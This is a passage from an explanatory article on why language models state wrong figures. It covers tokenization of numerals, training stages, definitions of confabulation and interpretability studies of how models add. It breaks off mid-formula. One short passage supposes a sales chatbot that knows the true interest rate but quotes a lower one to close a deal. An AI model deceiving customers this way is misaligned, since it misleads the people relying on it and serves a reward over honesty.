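# Why language models confabulate numbers, and when their quantitative advice can be trusted

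## Five ways a language model comes to state a number

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on trillions of words of existing writing, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. People ask these models for many figures, including interest rates, drug doses, market sizes, and a company's profit according to an attached report. Many of the figures they give are right, but others are made up and look just as precise and plausible.

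How much to trust a figure depends a good deal on how the model produced it. Nearly every figure comes from one of five tasks, and the following example includes all five. A small firm is considering a $240,000 loan, repaid monthly over 10 years. Its owner attaches the firm's accounts and asks a model whether the firm can afford the loan. The model's reply uses five figures.

| Task | Figure in the loan example | What the model has to go on |
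|---|---|---|
| Recalling | The going interest rate for such loans, 7.2% | Whatever its training text left behind |
| Reading from a document | Operating profit of $41,600 this year (the prior-year column shows $46,100) | The accounts |
| Calculating | A monthly payment of about $2,811 | A formula and its inputs |
| Estimating | The default rate of similar firms | Related facts, none of which is the answer |
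| Forecasting | Next year's sales | Past sales and general knowledge |

The verbs describe only the kind of problem and are not claims about mental acts. Unlike a recalled figure, an estimate is of a value that exists but does not appear in any text the model can draw on. A forecast is of a value that does not exist yet.

The result of one task can also be an input to another. The payment comes from the standard loan formula, P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where P is the $240,000, r is the monthly rate (7.2% divided by 12, or 0.006) and n is the 120 payments. That gives $2,811, which anyone can check with a calculator. But the model recalled the 7.2%. If lenders actually charge 8.2%, the payment is $2,937, and the model's answer is wrong even though its arithmetic is correct.

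Skill at one kind of number problem carries over to another less than one might expect. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) tested several commercial models on different sets of exercises. On isolated number exercises of familiar length, Google's Gemini 3 on its lowest reasoning setting got 92.5% exactly right, against 76.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On school word problems with altered numbers, the order reversed, with 26.4% for Gemini and 96.8% for GPT-5.4. Newer models have replaced both, so the scores don't describe current models, but the reversal is still a reason to distrust any single score for a model's skill with numbers.

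### How a model writes a figure

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens, rather than as letters or quantities. A fixed procedure called a tokenizer first cuts the text into these units. The numeral "41,600" (the written form, not the quantity) may be one token or several, depending on the tokenizer.

*Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) describes the remaining steps for the models it covers. The model looks up each token in a learned table that holds a long list of numbers for it. Each list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. One part of a layer brings in information from other tokens in the text, so the list for a token in "41,600" can reflect the heading "this year" above it. Another part transforms each token's list separately. Researchers call the list at a given layer and token a hidden state. After the last layer,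 the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Suppose the text so far reads "The going rate for such a loan is". The distribution might give 40% to "7", 35% to "6" and the rest to other tokens. If the model draws "7", it adds the decimal point and the "2" in later rounds. The owner sees only "7.2%", not the probabilities, so a "7" that had a 40% probability looks the same as one that had 99%.

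The model returns a distribution over tokens for every question, and a token is always chosen from it, so the procedure has no equivalent of a database search that finds no record. Abstention, which means declining to give a figure or saying that it is not known, happens only when the tokens of a phrase such as "I don't know" are chosen over a digit. Current models often write pages of working before they answer, and many can call a calculator or a search engine, but the same loop produces the working and the calls.

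### What training adds

The probabilities come from training, which has several stages. Most companies don't publish the details, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the full recipe for a family of models. The first and by far the largest stage is pretraining, in which the model practises predicting the next token on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. The next stage, called midtraining, uses a further 100 billion tokens chosen for mathematics, code and general knowledge.

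Pretraining gives a model nearly everything it can later recall. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the pretraining text carries no true-or-false labels, so the model has only examples of fluent writing to imitate. A web page with a wrong interest rate counts as much as a page with the right one. Pretraining also does not turn the model into an assistant. Verma's practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a freshly pretrained model that is asked "What is the capital of France?" and continues with more quiz questions, because quiz questions usually follow one another in its training text.

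Later training turns this predictor into a model that answers questions. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns the form of an answer by imitating good responses. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of responses and a judgment of which one people liked better. That judgment often comes from another model, which can be biased toward flattering responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a task many times, a program checks each result, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. According to Verma, imitation teaches a model to sound right, while reinforcement teaches it to be right, "but only when you can tell the difference", a condition that matters a great deal for numbers.

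### What counts as a confabulated number

A confabulated number is a figure stated as fact without support from reliable memory, a source, or a correct calculation. A grounded number is one a reader can trace to a given source or to a calculation on sourced inputs. A correctly recalled interest rate is neither, because the model's memory supports it but a reader cannot trace it.

A number is supported only if the whole claim containing it is supported. If a model reads the wrong column of the firm's accounts and states that "operating profit this year was $46,100", the number is confabulated even though 46,100 appears in the accounts. A lucky guess is also confabulated. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, it gave three different dates, all wrong. If one of them had been right, by a 1 in 365 chance, it would have been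 as unsupported as the others.

Several other errors look similar but need different remedies. If the model gives the monthly payment as $2,800, it has rounded. The relative error (the size of the error divided by the true value) is 0.4%, and asking for more digits fixes it. If 7.2% was the going rate two years ago, the figure is outdated. A model's training text contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff, so the remedy is a current source. If the accountant typed $41,600 where the ledger has $14,600, a model that reports $41,600 has quoted a wrong source correctly, and improving the model would not help. The same goes for mistakes in the training text. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) calls a model that repeats them "simply misinformed" and does not count the result as confabulation.

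A lie is different again, because it requires an aim to deceive. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, set aside cases in which a model "lies" (their quotation marks) in pursuit of a reward. An example would be a sales chatbot that has the true rate in its instructions but quotes a lower one to close the deal. The owner of the firm sees only "7.2%" and cannot tell whether the rate is invented, old or dishonest without looking it up.

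### Why "confabulation"

Most people call these errors hallucinations. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a language model has no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for a false memory that a patient produces without meaning to deceive, though they concede that the word is less familiar and less evocative. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also chose "confabulation". Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) applies the word to "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" and records the complaint of some commenters that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to machines. That complaint seems to apply to "confabulation" too. *Confabulation* (2024),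 a paper on the uses of such errors, describes both "hallucination" and "confabulation" as "anthropomorphizing analogies borrowed from psychiatry". Still, "confabulation" names the right fault, which is filling a gap with something plausible.

Researchers have not agreed on what "confabulation" means. NIST's definition is broad and includes output that contradicts the prompt or the model's earlier statements. Farquhar and colleagues use the word for an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used to sample tokens. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use it for a confident error that persists however the question is phrased.

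The last two definitions can classify the same error differently. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one when asked for the molecular target of the cancer drug sotorasib. They class this as confabulation. Kim and colleagues would class it as a "semantic illusion", because the model was able to give the right answer. The definition based on missing support covers both figures that change between attempts and figures that stay the same. This difference matters to anyone who tries to catch errors by asking twice, because repeating the question reveals only the errors that change.

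### Confidence and ranges

A default rate that the model offers as a rough estimate is not a confabulation. Nobody expects it, or a forecast of next year's sales, to be exact, but the owner needs some idea of how far off the figure might be. A model can give this as a level of confidence or a range.

A source is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about thirty of them. A calibrated source may still know little. One that gives every answer 50% confidence and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated but not much use.

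A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 90%. Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, tests whether that probability is accurate. If a model gives a hundred 90% intervals and only sixty contain the true value, its ranges are too narrow. Someone deciding on a single loan has only one interval, which is not enough to detect this.

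### Why models that prove theorems still misstate figures

All this may seem odd at the end of 2026, when language models do so well at mathematics. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Anthropic's model Claude. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. But models are less reliable at recalling facts. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of them correctly and the rest wrongly or not at all.

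The difference is mostly in how each result can be checked. Alpöge and Claude wrote their proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument and in principle rejects any that does not follow. According to 科学网's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), a Chinese news report, dozens of researchers ran the code independently, and the Lean community confirmed the proof within a day of its release. Nobody had to read the prose version, which exceeds 250,000 pages. An interest rate has no steps to check, so someone has to compare it with a record outside the model. In the loan example, anyone can check the monthly payment by working through it again, as with the proof, but they would have to look up the 7.2%.

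Training probably widens the gap. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs a program that can check answers. Mathematics provides an unlimited supply of problems that can be checked this way, and practice on some of them helps with others. A developer could also check recalled rates against an answer key, but training a model on one rate does little to help it recall another, because arbitrary facts can't be inferred from a pattern.

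Ettinger and colleagues, for example, compared their 32-billion-parameter Olmo reasoning model with its predecessor of the same size (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model). The score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 49.2 to 96.2, while the score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 37.2 to 30.9. The team had also changed the pretraining text, so neither difference can be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

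### What the evidence on mechanisms rests on

Researchers study a model's hidden states to find out why it wrote a wrong digit. They often use a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from those states. Farquhar and colleagues, for instance, trained one on the final hidden state to predict whether a model had answered a question correctly. This work requires access to a model's internals, which the companies with the strongest models generally don't give to outsiders.

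Much of the mechanistic evidence therefore comes from small open models. Shao and colleagues used six, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. In one of their examples, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was asked for the last number in a list ending in 8.26 and gave the number before it, 1.81. A leading model of late 2026 would be much less likely to make this mistake on such a short list. Since large and small models share a broad design, a mechanism found in a small one is a reasonable guess about a large one. But a large model's error rate can't be inferred from a small one's and has to be measured by testing the large model's own answers.

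## How numbers are cut into tokens

A language model's tokenizer cuts a numeral such as 41600 into tokens before the model processes it. Developers choose different ways to cut numerals, and the choice affects how well a model adds and compares numbers.

Byte pair encoding is the general-purpose method for building a vocabulary of tokens. It starts with single characters, merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. This works well for words, but a string of digits gets its own token only if it was common in that text. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which may have a single token for 710 but not for 711, and which splits numerals of the same length in different places.

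Many developers have since adopted a fixed rule for splitting numbers. Some tokenizers have a token for every string of one, two or three digits and cut longer numbers into chunks of three, usually from the left. Others make every digit a separate token. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, inspected the published vocabularies of open models and found both rules in wide use.

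| Scheme | Tokens for 41600 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based merging | Depends on the text behind the tokenizer | GPT-3, the first OLMo |
| Chunks of up to three digits | 416 and 00 | GPT-4, Llama 3, OLMo 2 |
| Single digits | 4, 1, 6, 0 and 0 | Mistral, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 |

Grouping digits into chunks reduces the number of tokens per number. According to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), the numeral 100 takes one token in Llama 3, three in Qwen and Gemma, and four in Mistral, which adds a token for a space in front. With fewer tokens, a model answers faster and sees more numbers in the same amount of training. But its vocabulary then contains over a thousand number tokens that start out unrelated. The token for 153 doesn't indicate that it is one less than 154, so the model has to learn that from the surrounding text.

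### Where the cut falls

Cutting from the left makes some additions awkward. For example, 3456 + 7890 = 11346 becomes 345|6 + 789|0 = 113|46. The chunks 345 and 789 are in tens, but 113 is in hundreds. To write 113, the model has to add 345 and 789 to get 1134, then move the 4 to the start of the next chunk. Cutting from the right gives 3|456 + 7|890 = 11|346. The last chunks are all in ones and the first chunks are all in thousands, so the model can add them chunk by chunk and carry the 1.

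In early 2024, Singh and Strouse measured how the direction in which numbers are cut affects addition. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to add numbers of seven to nine digits, with eight worked examples before each problem. Outsiders can't change these models' tokenizer, but none of its tokens contains both a digit and a comma, so writing 8302080 as 8,302,080 makes it group the digits in threes from the right. With commas, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

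Dollar signs or hash marks in the same places worked about as well as commas, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from commas being familiar. It also doesn't seem to come from extra tokens giving a model more steps in which to compute, because separators counted from the left, or extra spaces around the plus sign, did not help.

Most of the errors came from sums like the one above, whose answer is longer than either addend. When the numbers were written without commas, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of these sums right. In nearly all its wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. An error in the fourth digit of 11,831,536 changes the total by less than 1%, so someone checking only whether the answer was about the right size would miss it.

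When the answer was as long as at least one addend, GPT-3.5 got about 94% of sums right with numbers written without commas. Many of those sums had addends of different lengths, whose chunks didn't line up. So the difficulty seems to have been mainly in writing an answer whose chunks lined up with neither addend's, and less in reading misaligned addends.

GPT-3.5 also did nearly as well when the worked examples showed it how to rewrite the problem with commas before answering. The weakness was smaller in GPT-4 but larger again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume was a smaller model.

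More recent evidence supports the finding, but less dramatically. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 on 336 arithmetic problems. Some of these models did at least as well with standard commas as with plain digits. Unfamiliar formats were a bigger problem. When answers had to match the question's format, accuracy was lowest for the convention common in continental Europe and Latin America, which writes 922,436.38 as 922.436,38. The paper suggests that models mostly see digit groups separated by periods in internet addresses, which aren't used for arithmetic.

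Explaining the separators in the prompt hardly helped, but two worked examples raised accuracy by 20–60%. The study did not test step-by-step working or calculators, which might close the gap. Anyone with accounts in the European format can avoid the problem by converting the figures before giving them to a model.

### 9.11 and 9.9

For a time, the best-known numerical mistake of language models was the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Ni attributes this mistake to how the numbers are split into tokens. Many tokenizers produce 9|.|11 and 9|.|9, and the final token 11 is larger than the final token 9.

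That can't be the whole explanation, because models that read single digits have made the same kind of mistake. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) reproduces an answer from Qwen2.5-7B, which has no token for 11, to the question whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger. In its written working, the model compares the decimal parts as whole numbers, 11 and 8, and concludes that 9.11 is larger. Training text may contribute, since 9.11 comes after 9.9 in software versions and numbered sections. The layout of the question may also matter. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) tested the hypothesis that the error depends on format by comparing a plain wording with one that began with "Q:" in Llama-3.1-8B. If it does, the way the numbers are cut can't be the only cause, because both versions contain the same numerals.

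Large models now rarely fail this test. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, asked eight leading models of 2025 to pick the largest or smallest of two to five numbers, many of which shared their leading digits. The lowest score was 95.8%, and every model that wrote out its working at length scored above 99%. The failures described here are from 2024 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, though papers from 2026 still use 9.11 as an example of what language models get wrong.

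### Why output tokens set the task

Baeumel and colleagues argue that tokenization matters more for how a model writes than for how it reads, although researchers usually associate it with reading. Their reason is that training adjusts the model one output token at a time, according to the probability the model gave the correct token.

Suppose the correct answer is 578. If 578 is a single token, the model has to choose all three digits at once, from a thousand candidates. An answer of 577 is a wrong token, just as 112 would be, and the correction doesn't show which digit was wrong. If each digit is a token, the model makes three choices among ten candidates and gets a separate correction for each. A random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right either way, but the digit version is much easier to learn.

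Ordinary models use the same tokenizer for reading and writing, so the effects of each are hard to separate. Baeumel and colleagues therefore trained very small models, with about 3.4 million parameters, only to add numbers with sums up to 999. Some models read the inputs as single digits and others as whole numbers, and the researchers varied the form of the answer independently. They also reversed the digits, so that 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. With the units first, a model can work out each digit without looking ahead. They trained 720 models with various settings and tested them on 500 sums that the models had not seen in training. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over the five best saved models of each type.

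| | Answer in single digits | Answer as one token |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs in single digits | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Inputs as whole numbers | 0.986 | 0.853 |

The course of training gives better evidence than these scores that how a model writes numbers is what matters. Models that wrote single digits learned quickly and reliably from different random starting points, however they read the inputs, while models that wrote whole numbers learned less reliably. The scores alone don't establish this, because the two in the right-hand column should be close if output were the only factor, but they differ (0.989 and 0.853).

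The researchers found further support by training probes on the hidden states at the equals sign, just before the model began its answer. In models that wrote one digit at a time, the probes could recover only the first digit to be written, and their accuracy on the other two stayed near chance. In models that wrote the whole answer as one token, the probes found information about all three digits by the last layer, although a simple probe recovered the units digit only partly when each input number was also one token. A model seems to compute mainly what it needs for the next token.

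In the normal order, the first digit of a sum can depend on a carry from later digits, so predicting the next token sometimes requires looking ahead. When Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment in that order, probe accuracy for the second digit rose from 11% to 29% in models with single-digit inputs and from 12% to 69% in models with whole-number inputs. So these models had partly worked out later digits before writing the first, even though training did not reward them for it at that step.

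A separate experiment in *Convergent Evolution* (2026) also found that larger tokens can leave a model with less information about a number. On six-digit addition, a probe could read a number's last digit and whether it was even from the internal representations of a model that used three-digit chunks, but not from those of a model with a single token for most six-digit numbers. This may be partly because the second model's huge vocabulary left it with few examples of each token.

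How far this applies to large models is uncertain. Next-token loss works the same way at any size, but Baeumel and colleagues have only indirect evidence from full-sized models. Their experiment included neither written working, which lets a model spread a calculation over many tokens, nor reinforcement learning, which can reward a whole answer.

The argument complicates published comparisons of models. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 reported how the tested models split numbers into tokens, and 83 of the 120 (69%) compared models that split them differently without mentioning it. The difference could have a negligible or decisive effect on any particular comparison, and the papers don't give enough information to tell which. A higher score is weaker evidence of better reasoning if the models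 learned different tasks, though someone who only wants the model that gets the most sums right can ignore the reason for its score.

### Proposed replacements for number tokens

Models can make up for awkward tokens by writing out their working, but this takes many extra tokens. Kreitner and colleagues gave GPT-5 calculations with up to 15 significant digits and told it not to use a calculator. It got 14.2% of multiplications exactly right at the minimal reasoning setting and 97.8% at the highest, where it used an average of 8,749 tokens per problem. This heavy token use is the main argument for giving models a better way to represent numbers.

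Singh and Strouse had said the ideal test would be to train the same model on the same data with numbers cut into tokens in different ways. Kreitner and colleagues ran a small version of this test, training models with 117 million parameters on ordinary text and number exercises. The table gives the share of calculations each model got exactly right.

| Encoding | Addition | Multiplication | Division |
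|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks of up to three digits | 92.6% | 29.0% | 37.9% |
| Single digits | 96.2% | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| xVal | 0.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| BitTokens | 97.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% |

Kreitner and colleagues changed only the encoding and found that single-digit tokens did better than multi-digit chunks on all three operations, though an average addition took 49 tokens instead of 31. Reddy and colleagues found the opposite association, with accuracy falling as the number of tokens per digit rose. But they compared finished models that differed in many ways, on unusual formats and scripts, so the Kreitner result is better evidence about cause, at least for small models.

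xVal is a continuous encoding. It uses one token for every number and multiplies that token's list of internal values by the number itself, so that nearby quantities get nearby representations. Chetverina (2026), in *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning*, credits it with strong interpolation, meaning good predictions between values it has seen, but notes that it loses the exact digits. It also has a narrow range. Models rescale their internal values as they go, which would wipe out differences in size, so xVal has to squeeze all its inputs between −5 and 5. Kreitner and colleagues used a logarithmic version to fit in more numbers, and it still failed at nearly everything. An encoding like this might do for smooth measurements, but not for a firm's accounts.

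Kreitner and colleagues' BitTokens also use one token per number but keep the digits. They encode a number in the 64 bits that computers commonly use for decimals: one for the sign, 11 for the scale and 52 for the digits. They add the same bits for the number's reciprocal, which makes division easier to learn. Training corrects each bit separately, so the model gets detailed feedback that a single token for 578 doesn't provide. BitTokens therefore don't contradict Baeumel and colleagues' finding that whole-number outputs are hard to learn.

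Writing a number in one step can reduce accuracy when the calculation needs several steps. In models trained only to average short lists, BitTokens, which encode each number as a single token, scored 0.534 on a measure of how many leading digits were right, compared with 0.965 for single-digit tokens. Kreitner and colleagues think that models writing several tokens can refine the answer as they go. BitTokens also depended on a training schedule that moved from easy problems to hard ones. Without it, their multiplication score on the same measure fell from 0.991 to 0.385. A product built on BitTokens would still need a way to decide how many digits to show.

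A more cautious approach keeps the ordinary digits and adds information about their value. In *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) put a special token before each number and compute that token's internal values from the number's value. They tested this on GPT-2, a small design from 2019, which they trained from scratch on number exercises alone. The share of exact answers rose from 68.7% to 72.4% overall, and from 24.5% to 36.7% on multiplication, but accuracy on remainders after division fell slightly. Training took twice the resources. The gain is modest, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would carry over to a large model already trained on many numbers in text.

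Another approach keeps the tokens and changes how training scores mistakes. Standard training does not account for 7 being closer to 8 than 2 is. Number Token Loss, introduced by Zausinger and colleagues in 2025, penalises a wrong number more the further it is from the true one. Dutulescu and colleagues report that it improves arithmetic accuracy over standard training, and Chetverina points out that it preserves exact digits and works with any tokenizer. But penalising near misses less makes more sense for an estimate than for an invoice total, where an answer that is off by one is still wrong.

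All these methods change how developers train a model, so a user can't switch them on. For calculations, the practical alternative is to have the model call a calculator.

### What tokenization cannot explain

Better number tokens could help a model read the firm's profit of $41,600 or add up its expenses, but they would not supply a figure the model never learned. If a model answers 7% when the true default rate among similar firms is 4%, the error does not come from how the number was split, since it has only one digit, or from misreading or miscalculation. Likewise, a chatbot can write dates correctly and still invent a researcher's birthday. Kreitner and colleagues leave open whether BitTokens would help a large model memorise numerical facts, but even a perfect encoding can only store a fact that was in the training text.

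## How models represent numbers and calculate with them

A tokenizer turns "17" into a token, which is only a label. To add 17 to something, a model also needs an internal representation of the quantity. Language models represent a number's approximate size as a position along a line, and its exact value mostly as positions on several circles.

A circle of period 10 works like a dial with ten marks. Each count upwards moves the position by one mark, and the tenth returns it to the start, so 7, 17 and 27 share a mark. The position gives only the last digit. A circle of period 2 has two marks, one for even numbers and one for odd. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, gives the example of 17. It sits at 1 on the circle of period 2, at 2 on that of period 5, at 7 on that of period 10 and at 17 on that of period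 100.

A number n on a circle of period T has the coordinates cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T). Both rise and fall regularly as n grows, so researchers also call them waves. Longer periods give slower waves. Two weighted sums of the numbers in a hidden state are enough to give a point on one circle, so the model needs no special storage for these coordinates.

The circle of period 100 gives every number below 100 its own place, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a slight imprecision is enough to confuse 17 with 16 or 18. The circle of period 2 helps to tell them apart because it places 17 directly opposite both. The circles with long periods therefore carry a number's approximate size, and those with short periods carry its last digit and whether it is even. Goodfire thinks this is probably why models need several circles, but calls the question open.

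### How a model adds two numbers

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* how such waves, called "Fourier features", can combine into an answer. They trained GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of numbers up to 260 until it got 99.74% of new sums right. They then converted the hidden state after each layer into a prediction to see how the answer developed.

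The model approached the answer gradually. Between layers 20 and 30, its predictions were seldom exactly right but often within 10 of the correct sum. For 15 + 93, layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, and layer 45 favoured numbers with the right last digit. Adding just five waves together gave 108 the highest score. The slowest wave could not pick out 108 on its own, but the faster ones ruled out the neighbouring numbers.

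The model learned the digit information from ordinary text during pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network from scratch on sums alone, it learned only slow waves and made more mistakes. When they gave the network the pretrained model's embeddings for number tokens before training, it got every test sum right.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) combines the line and the circles into a helix, the coiled shape a point traces when it goes round a circle while moving along a line. The paper describes each number with only nine values, which give its position on a line and on circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100.

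Researchers tested whether models use this shape by giving a model a sum such as 20 + 31 and replacing the hidden state of the first number with the helix for a different number, such as 45. If the model relies on the helix, its score for 76, the answer to 45 + 31, should rise. Across such tests, the score for the new answer rose by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the new number's complete hidden state and 3.09 when they used a polynomial curve instead of the helix. So the helix contains most of what the model uses for addition.

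Circles are convenient for addition because angles add. Someone who turns a clock hand by three hours and then by five more has added 3 and 5. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Kantamneni and Tegmark traced this process through the layers:

1. The two numbers start as separate helices on their own tokens.
2. Attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from other tokens, copies both to the final token, mostly in layers 9 to 14.
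3. The feed-forward parts, which transform each token's list separately, combine them into the helix of the sum in layers 14 to 18.
4. Layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into scores for the possible answers.

The method sometimes gives wrong answers. Of the 10,000 possible sums of two numbers below 100, GPT-J got 80.5% right and Llama-3.1-8B got 98.0% right. The helix explained some other operations less well, including whole-number division and multiplication by 1.5, so models probably also store numbers in ways that nobody has described yet.

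*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account so far, for Llama-3.1-8B. It traces most of the adding to 28 neurons in layer 18, where a neuron is one small unit of a layer's feed-forward part. Switching off these 28 cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that layer cut it only to 86%.

The neurons form groups, one for each period, and each group computes the remainder when the sum is divided by its period. For 6 + 8, the group for period 5 adds the remainders 1 and 3 to get 4, while the group for period 10 computes the last digit, which is also 4. Switching off just the two neurons for period 2 moved probability from the correct answer to the numbers on either side of it, which is good evidence that waves with short periods distinguish neighbouring numbers.

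Llama uses the same neurons for dates. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. But Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal size to control the answer by moving positions on them, so the circles are unlikely to be the whole mechanism.

### Why different models arrive at the same waves

In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) examined the token embedding tables of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They used a probe designed to detect wave patterns. In almost all the models, it recovered the exact value of nearly every number from 0 to 999, including numbers left out of the probe's training. Earlier probes, designed to detect a straight-line pattern, had recovered numbers only roughly, which suggested that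 models store them imprecisely.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much the same team, looked beyond the token table by training probes on numbers in ordinary sentences about medicine, cooking, dates and arithmetic. In most cases the probes were more than 90% accurate, and most of the weak results came from the first and last layers. Probes trained on bare sums did much worse on ordinary sentences, which is a reason for some caution about the addition studies, which used bare sums or short set phrases.

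Models also represent numbers longer than one token fairly well. A probe reading the last token of a long number could recover the chunk just before it with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers of more than three tokens, which in these models means about a billion and up. A firm's profit of $41,600 is well below that.

Štefánik and colleagues also compared eight models from the Llama, Phi and OLMo families and found that all of them had the same 63 strongest wave frequencies. The perfect match is less striking because the researchers chose 63 as the largest number for which all the models agreed. Still, agreement was much lower for tokens that weren't numbers.

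*Convergent Evolution* offers an explanation for the agreement. It found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system it examined, including word tables that predate large language models. The same peaks appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. A model can therefore pick up the waves without learning anything useful about digits.

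Strong peaks do not show that a model can use the digits. The researchers trained several 300-million-parameter networks on the same text and used probes to try to read the last digit of each number. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probes scored 85 on a transformer, the design behind most current language models. They scored near 0 on an LSTM, an older design, even though its peaks were stronger.

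The text also mattered. When the researchers swapped numbers between passages, so that the numbers no longer matched the surrounding words, the transformer's score fell from 85.4 to 28.8. When they allowed only one number in each stretch of text, the score fell to 45.0. Models seem to learn digits both from the words around a number and from other numbers nearby.

These results make the 63 shared frequencies weak evidence that models handle numbers well. The experiments in which changing a hidden state changed the answer are much stronger evidence. OLMo 2 32B is an exception to the pattern. Its token table has hardly any waves, yet Kadlčík and colleagues found that the model got only 0.05% of sums wrong.

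### Accurate storage, wrong answers

It is odd that models get sums wrong if they store numbers so accurately. Kadlčík and colleagues had several models add two numbers below 500 without written working, then counted how many of the wrong sums included a number that their probe could not read correctly from the token table.

| Model | Sums answered wrongly | Share of those with a badly stored number |
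|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 39% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 21% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 41% |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58% | 5% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.45% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 8% |
| Phi 4 15B | 0.00% | no errors |

Poorly stored numbers cause some errors. In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. After the researchers adjusted those four entries to fit the pattern, errors on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. But most wrong sums in the table involved only well-stored numbers, so the error usually arises later, during the calculation or while the model writes the answer.

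In many cases a model computes the correct result internally but still gives a wrong answer. Feucht and colleagues studied date questions that Llama had answered wrongly, such as which month is twenty months after October. They copied the relevant part of the hidden state into a plain addition problem, and in 63% of these trials Llama then wrote the correct sum (30 in this example). In those trials, Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

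Štefánik and colleagues similarly found that when a model got a multiplication wrong, a probe on at least one of its layers could read the correct product 26.3% of the time. For subtraction, the figure was 56.8%. These figures may be too high, because a model has many layers and each gives the probe another chance to be right.

The researchers also pushed hidden states towards the wave pattern of the correct answer, which fixed up to 30% of wrong multiplications and up to 42% of wrong divisions. This shows that the wave pattern affects the answer, but the method isn't a practical remedy because it requires knowing the correct answer first.

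### Carries as noisy estimates

A language model writing a sum from left to right has to look ahead for carries. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the model does this by estimating a continuous quantity and rounding it down, which is one account of how a correct calculation turns into a wrong digit.

They call the quantity the carry potential, Φ. For any digit of the answer, it is the total of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the total of the column after that divided by 100, and so on:

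Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

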